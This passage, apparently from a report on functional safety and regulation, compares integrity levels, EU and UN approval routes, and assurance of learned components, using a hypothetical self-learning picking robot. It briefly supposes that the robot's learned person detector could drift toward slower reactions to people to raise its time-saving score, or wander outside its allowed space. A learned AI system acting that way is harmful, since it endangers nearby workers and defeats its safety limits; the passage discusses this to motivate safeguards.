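| The system steers too much and forces the car out of its lane | D | D | D | D |

In the first two rows, the same Level 2 system gets ASIL B or ASIL D depending on the driver. Since people supervise automation badly, Brewer and colleagues think it may be prudent to assume an inattentive driver unless the car has a reliable way to check. A camera used for this check becomes a safety function itself and needs its own assessment.

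In the third row, the level makes no difference because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel, and even an attentive driver may be unable to correct a sudden swerve in time.

The grade can also depend on which part of the car causes the hazard. Brewer and colleagues rated unintended sideways movement ASIL D if a steering fault causes it but ASIL B if a brake fault does, because the driver can then still steer. One function can also have more than one grade. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that gentle braking must meet ASIL D, while hard braking generally gets a lower ASIL. This is probably because drivers seldom brake hard, which lowers the exposure.

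### The risk graph for machinery

Makers of machinery have two standards for the reliability of safety functions, as Lundteigen explains in a university course text: ISO 13849, which uses performance levels, and IEC 62061, which uses SILs. ISO 13849-1 has a risk graph, a branching diagram with three questions that each have two possible answers. Wieland's *Safety Guidelines* (2018) words them roughly as follows:

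- Severity: is the injury slight and normally reversible (S1), or severe and normally irreversible, including death (S2)?
- Exposure: are people near the hazard infrequently or briefly (F1), or frequently or for long periods (F2)?
- Avoidance: can people avoid the hazard or limit the harm under specific conditions (P1), or is this barely possible (P2)?

The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. The table below combines the graph in *10 steps to performance level* with the failure rates in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*. The last column shows which SIL covers the same range of rates.

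| Performance level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | SIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | S1 F1 P1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | S1 F1 P2 or S1 F2 P1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | S1 F2 P2 or S2 F1 P1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | S2 F1 P2 or S2 F2 P1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours | 2 |
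| e | S2 F2 P2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours | 3 |

A dangerous failure means that the safety function does not work. For example, a robot may no longer stop when its scanner detects a leg. Someone gets hurt only if they are in the way before anyone notices the fault, but the rates still matter for a large fleet. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 4 million hours. The protective stop would fail on about 40 of them each year at the worst rate that level b allows, and on one every two and a half years at the worst rate for level e.

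The risk graph gives only the level that a function needs. To find the level that a design achieves, engineers look at four main properties, which ISO (2023) lists in the current edition of ISO 13849-1. For the picking robot's stop, they would ask:

- Architecture: does the stop signal travel through one circuit or two?
- Time to dangerous failure: how long does each circuit last on average before it fails in a way that prevents a stop?
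- Diagnostic coverage: what share of those failures does the robot detect by testing itself?
- Common-cause failure: could one event, such as a power surge, disable both circuits?

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) is a long guide to applying the standard, and was published by Germany's statutory accident insurers.

The risk graph depends on judgement as much as the ASIL table does. Choosing between P1 and P2 is especially hard, because the choice depends on how fast the machine moves, how much room people have and whether they know what it is about to do. The 2016 edition of the standard added a parameter for the probability that a hazardous event occurs. Wieland leaves this parameter out of its version of the graph on the grounds that the standard provides no method for justifying a value.

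### A heavy fixed-rule arm and a light self-optimising robot

Suppose a factory uses a large robot arm to lift engine blocks. The arm follows fixed rules and has repeated the same movements for ten years. A blow from it could kill someone (S2), workers load parts beside it all day (F2), and it moves too fast for them to step aside (P2). The function that stops the arm when someone comes too close therefore needs performance level e, the highest.

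A workshop has a small self-optimising robot that sorts sample bottles and adjusts its own movements every night to sort faster. Its arm is light and padded and its motors are weak, so it can at most bruise someone (S1). People work next to it all day (F2), but they can easily pull a hand away (P1). With these ratings, its protective stop needs performance level b.

The sorting robot ranks higher than the heavy arm on any scale of learning, and it probably needs less help from people too. But its stop may fail up to a hundred times as often, if each robot only just meets its requirement. A buyer who set the stop's reliability by level of autonomy or learning would require a more reliable stop on the sorting robot, when the heavy arm is the one that needs it.

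Level b is justified only if S1 and P1 remain true whatever the software learns. The weak motors guarantee S1, because no new policy can make them stronger. P1 needs a similar guarantee, such as a fixed speed limit, because otherwise the robot might learn to move too fast for people to avoid. The risk graph's result can also be too low if a standard for the particular type of machine demands more. *10 steps to performance level* tells the designer to check first for such a standard and, if one exists, to use it as a template.

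### When a system works as built and is still dangerous

Integrity levels address malfunctions, which include random hardware faults and systematic errors. A random hardware fault occurs when a part wears out or breaks, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers can use tests and records of similar parts to estimate how often this happens, so a limit on failures per hour makes sense.

A systematic error is a mistake in the specification, design or code, so every copy of the product has it and fails whenever the triggering conditions arise. Lohn cites an aviation software standard that warns against quantifying the likelihood of such errors in the same way as hardware failures. Safety standards therefore deal with them mainly through the development process, calling for more rigorous specification, review and testing at higher integrity levels.

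Neither approach works well for a system that has no fault and does exactly what its designers specified. Becker and colleagues consider a lane-centring system that switches itself off when the driver stops paying attention. The sensors correctly detect that the driver is looking away, and the software correctly switches the system off, which may leave nobody steering the car.

Learned perception can cause the same kind of problem. Suppose the maker of version 3 of the picking robot replaces the laser scanner with a camera and software that has learned to recognise people. Someone kneels to pick up a dropped label, and the software misses them because nearly everyone in its training images was standing. No part has broken, and the code has no mistakes. Hardware that meets level e would not prevent this failure, because it would reliably pass the software's wrong output to the motors.

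One simple approach is to count each missed person as a failure and compare the rate with the bands for performance levels. Lohn makes a similar calculation for software that classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To make only one error in a thousand hours, the software would have to classify 99.999997 per cent of images correctly. That error rate would still be a hundred times the highest failure rate that level b allows.

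The comparison is too harsh in one way, because the software gets another image a tenth of a second later, so a single miss may do no harm. But engineers cannot multiply the error rates for successive images, because the errors are not independent. If the software misses a kneeling person in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. The failure rate then depends mostly on how often people in the warehouse kneel in front of the robot.

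ISO 21448, a separate standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a function works as specified but is inadequate. It centres on finding the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, a reflective lorry or foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make known hazardous scenarios safer by improving the function or restricting its operating conditions. They also test widely to find unknown hazardous scenarios, until they have good grounds to believe that the remaining risk is acceptable.

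ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL A to D levels in ISO 26262, and meeting one standard does not satisfy the other. A driverless car's camera can have excellent electronics and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in fancy dress, or it can recognise every pedestrian in tests and then lose power. An assessor who finds "ASIL D" in a safety case should therefore ask what evidence covers situations in which nothing breaks. ISO 21448 does not apply to warehouse robots, but the question is just as useful for version 3.

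### Whether more autonomy means more criticality

For cars, autonomy and criticality are often not independent, because a machine with more autonomy has fewer people to catch its mistakes. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 up. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that older parts of the vehicle will inherit higher ASILs than their designers planned for. For example, Brewer and colleagues assigned ASIL B to a sudden loss of electric power steering assistance, because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. A driverless system that can steer only through the same motor would lose control of the car if the motor failed.

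Autonomy raises criticality in these cases because it removes the person who would have avoided the harm. It does not raise criticality if that person could not have helped. For example, a complete loss of hydraulic braking is already rated ASIL D, the highest grade, in a car with no automation.

In other cases, autonomy removes the person who was in danger. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a robot that inspects nuclear sites, where one benefit of autonomy is that people can stay away from the radiation. If the robot replaces an inspector who used to walk beside a remote-controlled machine, people are near it less often. Exposure then falls from F2 to F1, and a stop that needed level e now needs level d. Safety functions for other hazards, such as the robot damaging a container of waste, may still need a high level.

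Sometimes the person whose decisions a robot takes over was not protecting anyone. The operator who chooses grasps for version 2 of the picking robot sees a carton on a screen, not the aisle. If version 3 makes those choices itself, the robot becomes more autonomous, but people in the aisle can still get out of its way as easily as before. One factor in the risk graph is whether the endangered person can avoid the harm, and a distant operator often has little effect on that.

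Even for driverless cars, rating every failure C3 may be too crude. Brewer and colleagues chose C3 for Levels 4 and 5 because ISO 26262 gave no clear guidance and C3 was the most conservative option. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to supplement controllability when there is no driver. Transferability is how well the car can hand control to its fallback before a fault causes harm, rated from T0 (best) to T3. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do, so that a pedestrian, for example, has time to step back.

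They also compare the fallback a maker designed with the one the car can achieve in a particular place. A car might qualify for T0 on an open motorway, where it can always reach the hard shoulder, but T2 in a tunnel, where it can only stop in its lane. They would reject a claim of T0 for the tunnel unless the maker changed the design or the operating conditions.

This is more informative than a blanket C3, and it gives makers a reason to build good fallbacks. But the reasoning could become circular if engineers used it to lower an ASIL. A good fallback would justify a lower ASIL, but that ASIL would then apply to the fallback, which might no longer be reliable enough to justify it. Brewer and colleagues avoid this by accepting help from other vehicle systems only if they are sufficiently independent. Shinde and colleagues offer their measures for standards bodies to consider, so an assessor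 cannot yet use them in place of the standard's classes.

Criticality can also change while the autonomy level stays the same. All four versions of the picking robot have the same heavy arm (S2) and share aisles with people all day (F2). If the arm moves slowly enough for people to step aside (P1), the protective stop needs level d in every version. Over six months, version 4 then shortens its cycle time, partly by moving the arm faster. If people can no longer step aside in time, P1 becomes P2 and the stop needs level e, although the maker built it for level d. A safety monitor that limits the arm's speed, and that the learned policy cannot override, would prevent this.

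## Finding the approval route for a car or an industrial robot

Once engineers have built a safety function to the required integrity level, the maker, an independent assessor or a government authority has to accept their evidence. For cars, the automation level largely determines which rules apply. For industrial robots in the European Union, who does the assessment depends mainly on whether machine learning performs a safety function, and the autonomy level has almost no effect.

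### Type approval and self-certification of cars

In countries with type approval, a maker needs a government authority's approval before it sells the first car. The authority examines a sample vehicle and the maker's documents, and its approval covers every car of the same type. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use type approval, as the lawyers Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

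In the United States and Canada, makers certify their own vehicles. A US maker declares that a car meets the federal safety standards and can sell it without waiting for approval from the regulator, NHTSA, which checks afterwards by testing cars, investigating defects and ordering recalls. Most of the standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and they were written for vehicles with human drivers. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* describes a project that reviewed 81 of them to find where vehicles with automated driving might have trouble showing that they comply. For example, a test that starts with a driver pressing the brake pedal cannot be run as written on a car without one.

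Under self-certification, much of the federal scrutiny of how well a car drives itself comes after the car is on the road. The automation level affects whether a company must report crashes, because NHTSA's crash-reporting rules apply to automated driving systems and to Level 2 driver assistance. A company whose cars offer only Level 1 cruise control does not have to file these reports.

Two UN agreements connect the national systems. Countries in the 1958 agreement adopt binding UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals, so a car that one member has approved can be sold in the others without further checks. Countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, develop Global Technical Regulations. These have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law, and they don't require countries to recognise each other's approvals. Some countries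 belong to both agreements.

### UN rules for assisted and automated driving

The UN has one set of rules for systems that help a driver (up to SAE Level 2) and another for systems that replace the driver (Level 3 and above).

| SAE level | UN rules | The person's role | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems | Drives throughout | In force since September 2024 |
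| 3 | Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems | Takes over on request | Awaiting the end of an objection period |
| 4 and 5 | Regulation No. 185 | None | Awaiting the end of an objection period |

The European Union's published text of Regulation No. 171 states that Level 2 systems assist the driver and never replace them. The driver therefore remains responsible for controlling the car. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage.

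The forum that writes the UN vehicle rules adopted the automated driving rules on 24 June 2026, in identical form under both agreements. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which comes into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties do so. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives about one month for the rules to take effect, but Sandhu and colleagues connect a delay of that length with Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which is not binding by itself.

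Blocking the regulation would take 13 objections, since the 1958 agreement has 62 parties according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. More than half of them voted in June, all in favour, so the regulation will very probably pass. Until then, manufacturers can seek approval under narrower rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, and the European Union has its own type-approval rules for automated driving systems.

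Regulation No. 185 contains few tests with a fixed pass mark. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. Sandhu and colleagues describe the main steps. The maker sets up a safety management system, which auditors examine. It then submits a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" throughout its operational design domain. After approval, the maker must promptly report critical events, including collisions and any driving outside that domain, and submit safety data every year.

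The benchmark is stricter than the average human driver, the standard used in the IIHS study of Waymo, so a maker could not rely on a similar result alone to meet it.

The UN rules also add duties that the SAE level does not include. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they separate features that need a fallback user from features that do not. A feature that needs one, roughly Level 3, must verify that the person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. J3016 treats stopping in the lane as a last resort at Level 3, whereas the UN rules require the maker to build and justify a controlled stop.

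A car whose software keeps learning in service has no clear route to approval. The framework assumes that the software does not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes how the car drives. Sandhu and colleagues call this a prohibition, but even if it is only an assumption, a maker whose car retrained itself overnight would have to argue against it. Software that is trained and then fixed fits the framework much better, but the approval applies to a particular version. *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022) reports the UN working party's view that a new version of AI-based software needs approval if the software is relevant to type approval.

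The rules will probably change soon after they take effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that drafted them has asked for authority to prepare amendments and expects at least two rounds. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed that makers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan makes sense because a software mistake in one car is usually present in every car that runs the same software.

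A carmaker assigns the SAE level itself, so it has some control over which rules apply to its car. Rivian's supervised point-to-point system, for example, counts as driver assistance, but nearly the same software without a supervising driver would need the full safety case for automated driving. The lighter rules for supervised systems are reasonable when the driver does supervise, but they still apply when drivers supervise badly and the car's main safeguard is therefore weak.

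### Responsibility under China's draft law

China's rules also change at the point where the car takes over all the driving. In August 2026 the legislature published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, and MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives 26 September as the end of the comment period. In an English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the chapter on autonomous vehicles defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that continuously performs all the dynamic driving tasks under its design operating conditions. This definition includes Levels 3, 4 and 5. The chapter never mentions Level 3 by number, although news reports describe the revision as a law about Level 3.

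If such a car breaks a traffic rule while the function is on, the manufacturer or importer has to deal with the violation. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the automation has to prove it. When the function is off, the car counts as an ordinary car and the usual rules for drivers apply, as they do for any car with only driver assistance.

If a car runs a red light at Level 2 while its owner reads a message, the owner is responsible, because the car was only assisting. If the car was driving itself at Level 3, the maker is responsible unless it can show, for example, that the owner had grabbed the wheel. Responsibility is harder to assign when the violation happens a few seconds after the car has asked the owner to take over, because the chapter does not specify when a handover ends. The chapter leaves the detailed handling of violations to later rules.

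A traffic fine is also different from compensation for an injury. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reads the draft as shifting liability for both violations and crashes to the carmaker. The chapter clearly supports this for violations. For crashes, it lets the police retrieve the car's data, requires the maker to cooperate with the investigation and makes insurance compulsory, but it does not state that the maker must compensate the victim, so an insurer should not treat that question as settled.

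Before a maker could get a production licence, a qualified testing body would also have to check that the car obeys traffic rules. The maker would have to prevent the function from switching on outside its design conditions, train owners to use it, and avoid advertising it for use outside those conditions.

China has separate technical standards for different levels. A standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not cover automated parking, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. Makers of Level 3 cars will have to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). For Level 2, Yicai's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* describes a draft standard that mostly follows the UN rules.

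China's level numbers match SAE's more closely than the duties attached to them do. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), which covers an earlier draft of the standard for automated driving, concludes that the draft's requirements bring Level 3 cars closer to SAE Level 4 in capability. A car that meets SAE's definition of Level 3 might therefore fail China's requirements for that level.

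### Machine learning as the trigger for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some summaries give 14 January, the original date before a correction. Makers can keep selling stock that was lawfully on the market before the regulation applies. A robot that first goes on sale after that has to meet the new rules, even if it is identical to one sold earlier.

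The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary cars because vehicle law covers them, but it applies to machinery mounted on a vehicle. If a company bolted the picking robot's arm to a delivery van, the van would need vehicle approval and the arm would have to meet the regulation.

Annex I lists the exceptions to self-assessment in two parts. Part A contains the six categories that always need a third party, which the regulation calls a notified body because a member state has to designate it. Two of the six concern machine learning:

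- Point 5 covers safety components, sold separately, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure safety functions.
- Point 6 covers machinery with built-in systems of the same kind that nobody has sold separately.

The two points prevent gaps and duplication in assessment. A camera company that sells a learned person detector to robot makers has the detector assessed under point 5. A robot maker that develops its own detector needs an assessment under point 6, but only of the detector, and assesses the rest of the robot itself.

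Part B includes conventional devices that detect people, such as the picking robot's laser scanner, and logic units that ensure safety functions. Their makers can assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements.

A machine's autonomy level and integrity level do not determine whether it falls under Part A. The heavy fixed-rule arm that lifts engine blocks needs a stop with performance level e, yet its maker can assess it without a notified body. If the small sorting robot relied on a continuously learning detector to stop for people's hands, that detector would need third-party assessment, even though the robot's stop needs only level b.

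The European Commission decides which products present a serious potential risk by considering severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, much as engineers do with the risk graph. But a product goes into Part A of the list only if there is a further reason to distrust the maker's own assessment, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Engineers have very little experience with the failure rates of learned detectors, compared with decades of experience with those of relays. The Commission can move a category to Part B, so the treatment of machine learning may become lighter once suitable standards exist.

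Under the regulation, a safety function must serve a protective measure that removes or reduces a risk, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A learned grasping policy can drop a carton on someone's foot, but it is not a safety function because its purpose is to pick up cartons. Separate measures protect the foot, such as a gripper that stays closed if the power fails or a stop that keeps the robot away from people.

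An assessor can check whether learned software is part of a robot's safety functions by imagining the robot without it. If the robot would be worse at picking objects but protect people just as well, the software is outside the safety functions. If the robot relies on the learned policy to slow down near people, the policy is part of the safety functions, regardless of how it is marketed.

### What the control system must and must not do

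Annex III of the regulation contains the health and safety requirements, and its section 1.2.1 covers control systems. Some of that section's rules apply to every machine. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. The machine must also log interventions and the versions of safety software installed, and each entry must remain available for five years after the upload.

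Three further duties apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays inherently safe.

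These duties are the main place where autonomy affects the requirements, but the regulation does not define any levels.

For example, version 4 of the picking robot might learn that cutting through the packing area saves ten seconds a trip. The packing area is outside its movement space, so the control system has to prevent this. The robot might also learn to push a stray pallet aside instead of driving round it. That may be inside the movement space, but moving pallets is not part of the robot's task.

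The rule on hazardous changes also covers version 4, whose arm gradually gets faster. The maker therefore needs a safety monitor that limits the arm's speed, or some other way to prevent the change. Without the rule, the monitor would only be good practice.

The recording duty is less specific, because the regulation does not state how much detail is enough. Learned software that decides ten times a second whether a person is near makes 144 million decisions a year if the robot runs for 4,000 hours. At 100 bytes each, the results take up 14.4 gigabytes. Storing a 100-kilobyte camera image with each result raises the total to about 14.4 terabytes. The results alone would show that the software missed someone, but an investigator would probably need the images to find out why.

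Version 4's changes do not automatically require a new assessment. The regulation's "substantial modification" category covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan, and the maker of version 4 planned for the robot to change. Instead, the original risk assessment has to cover the foreseeable hazards of how the robot's behaviour is intended to evolve. This is hard to do because the assessment takes place before the robot has learned anything in the customer's warehouse.

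The category matters more for owners. If a warehouse owner replaced the laser scanner with a learned camera system that the maker had not planned for, the change could well be a substantial modification, and the owner would then take on the maker's legal duties.

### Whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen model

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. On a narrow reading, the term means behaviour that can change after the machine goes into service, as in version 4. A wide reading also includes behaviour that machine learning shaped before release, as in version 3. The choice of reading matters a great deal in practice because most machine-learning systems in use are trained first and then stay fixed (Intertek, 2025).

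Intertek, a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading, under which even a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would be self-evolving. It argues that the risks arise because learned behaviour is complex and hard to predict, whether or not the learning continues. A frozen neural network that guards a machine still responds to patterns it has never seen before, and no programmer wrote those responses.

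This is a good argument about the purpose of the law. The reasons for putting a category in Part A include a lack of standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, and both apply to a person detector with frozen parameters. If the detector has learned to overlook kneeling people, it is dangerous from its first day of use.

The wording favours the narrow reading. In ordinary English, something self-evolving changes by itself, but the maker of version 3 changed the policy and then stopped. The categories in Part A mention self-evolving behaviour and machine learning separately, and if every learned system counted as self-evolving, the first condition would add nothing to the second. Annex III also refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which does not fit well with a model that stays the same.

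Intertek cites expert interpretations without naming the experts, and it sells assessments of this kind, so its view should not count as neutral. The wording seems to support the narrow reading slightly better, but a court might give more weight to the purpose, and only official guidance or a judgment will settle the matter.

A maker that wrongly assumes the narrow reading will have sold robots without a compulsory assessment and may have to withdraw them, whereas one that wrongly assumes the wide reading will only have paid for an assessment it did not need. For a frozen person detector, it is therefore prudent to ask a notified body before the design is final. Learned grasping outside the safety functions does not require third-party assessment on either reading.

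### How machinery moved within the AI Act

Until July 2026, a robot maker using AI for a safety function faced requirements under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For "high-risk" systems, the AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B laws, and the requirements are supposed to come through the product law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

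The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The act must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can follow the AI Act's standards, and high-risk systems that meet them are presumed to conform.

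Supporters see this as removing duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a maker should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI in a safety component and for the complete machine. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not eliminate them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* also promises an equivalent level of health and safety. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

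Critics worry that the change weakens protection. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the political agreement behind it the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation and attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor. A wiki is weak evidence about motives, but the worry about protection does not depend on why the change was made.

The text of the Omnibus backs the supporters, because it specifies which parts of the AI Act the delegated act has to reflect, including quality management and monitoring after sale. But the delegated act does not exist yet, and EUROGIP notes that its effect will depend on its content. Parliament or the Council can also object to it, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not automatically return if it were late. The delegated act will add requirements about health and safety only, whereas the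 AI Act also protects fundamental rights.

The delay to August 2028 is separate from machinery's move out of Section A. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to that date for AI in products that stayed in Section A, so an objection to the delay applies to the whole package, not to machinery in particular.

Makers must still assess risks before harmonised standards appear. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise them to use current technical standards in the meantime, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply from January 2027 even if the harmonised standards are not ready.

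The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A system has one only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that solely optimises performance or provides convenience does not qualify, even inside a regulated machine. This would exclude version 4's cycle-time optimisation. As with SAE levels, the classification starts from what the maker declares, so an assessor has to compare the declared purpose with what the software actually does.

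### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

The Machinery Regulation sets goals, and standards describe ways to reach them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that install them in a workplace. A robot arm may be safe by itself but dangerous once someone attaches a knife to it, so the installer has to assess the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby.

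The 2025 edition specifies reliability requirements for individual safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition, which relied largely on a single default level. It also incorporates ISO's previously separate guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, and adds cybersecurity requirements. Its preferred term is "collaborative application" rather than "collaborative robot", because the same arm can be safe beside people in one job and not in another. The standard does not grade robots by autonomy.

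The picking robot needs more than ISO 10218 because its arm is on a moving base. Makers commonly use ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks, for the base. They then have to consider the arm and base together, because a stop gentle enough for the base may still swing a loaded arm into the aisle.

A robot that has to balance, such as a two-legged humanoid, may fall on someone if it loses power, whereas a robot on four wheels normally stays upright. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Accounts of its progress differ, and a draft can change before publication, so a buyer should check the current stage in ISO's catalogue and ask any maker that advertises compliance which draft it means.

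Balancing robots must still comply with the law even though there is no settled standard for them. Annex III of the European Union's regulation requires a machine to be stable enough to avoid falling, and its emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped, but it also allows an operational stop that keeps the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid could use this to stand still under power while someone walks past. But its balance control would then be helping to protect people. If that control were learned, it might count as machine learning that ensures a safety function, and the humanoid could then need a notified body.

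### The four picking robots under EU law

In the simplest design, the laser scanner triggers the protective stop in all four versions, and no learned software can delay or override it. The scanner's maker handles compliance with the rules for devices that detect people. The picking robot's maker can then do its own assessment of the robot, whether the robot follows written rules, uses a frozen policy or keeps learning.

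The result changes if learned software controls the stop, as when a camera system running such software replaces the scanner. In version 3 the maker freezes the software before delivery, while in version 4 the software keeps learning in the warehouse.

| Version | Who assesses the stop if the scanner triggers it | Who assesses the stop if learned software triggers it | Do the special duties for self-evolving machines apply? |
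| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | The maker | Does not arise, because they have no learned software | No |
| 3 | The maker | A notified body on the wide reading, the maker on the narrow one | Only on the wide reading |
| 4 | The maker | A notified body | Yes |

Only version 3's approval route depends on the dispute. If the camera software is built into the robot, the robot's maker does the assessment under the narrow reading. If another company sells the software separately as a safety component, it falls under Part B because it is also a device that detects people. Even under the narrow reading, that company would need a notified body if no harmonised standard covered learned detectors.

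For version 4, the scanner design means the maker doesn't need third-party assessment by a notified body, but must still meet the duties on task, movement space and correction. These duties apply to the control system of a self-evolving machine even if the learning only affects how it picks.

The learned stop in version 4 is much harder to justify. The robot's objective is to save time, and every stop slows it down. If the detector could learn from the same objective, it might become slower to react to people at the edge of its view, because this would improve its score. The regulation forbids such changes, so the maker would have to show that they cannot happen. Freezing the detector while the picking policy continues to learn would be easier to defend, but the frozen detector would raise the same legal question as the one in version 3.

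A car-style autonomy scale would not help with any of these decisions. A remote-controlled arm could need assessment by a notified body if it had a learned person detector, even though a person controls every movement.

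## Assuring a trained component that is fixed before release

The maker or notified body that assesses version 3 of the picking robot can use test results from before delivery, because the software doesn't change afterwards. But nobody can check a trained network line by line, the way engineers check ordinary code.

### Data in place of a specification

For a conventional safety function, engineers write down what the software must do, split that description into smaller requirements, and trace each one to particular lines of code and a test. For example, a reviewer of version 1's protective stop can find the line that compares the scanner's reading with the edge of the stop zone. In machine learning, representative data replaces the detailed specification, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

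For example, a learned, camera-based person detector could replace version 3's laser scanner. Its developers collect images x₁ to xₙ, and people label them with the right answers, y₁ to yₙ. The developers assume some unknown function f links images to answers, so that y = f(x). They adjust a network until its function, h, comes close to f on average over the examples. A single high-definition image contains more than 6 million numbers, so the examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and nobody has written down what h should do with the rest.

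Training reduces the average error, so the remaining errors tend to cluster where examples are scarce. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the people in the test images are kneeling, and the detector misses 40 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Overall, it misses 0.3 per cent of the people in the test images. In a warehouse with low shelves, where 5 per cent of people are kneeling, the same detector misses 2.1 per cent, seven times the rate in the test.

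The problem can be worse for a policy that moves the robot. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) point out that a robot's actions change its surroundings and therefore what it senses next. If version 3 knocks a carton askew, its next image may show the carton in a position that no demonstrator recorded, which makes the next grasp more likely to fail too.

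### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component despite the missing specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its requirements, justifying the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

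The requirement has to come from the hazard, not from what the software can achieve. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this number by the number of signs the car meets in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The car films each sign in many frames, so they work out how many frames the detector has to get right. Their illustrative requirements are correct detection in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, a false detection in less than 1 per cent of frames, and a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

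For the picking robot, the maker first needs to know how far away the detector must notice someone. If the robot travels at speed v, reacts in time t and brakes at rate a, while a person walks towards it at speed u, the distance is
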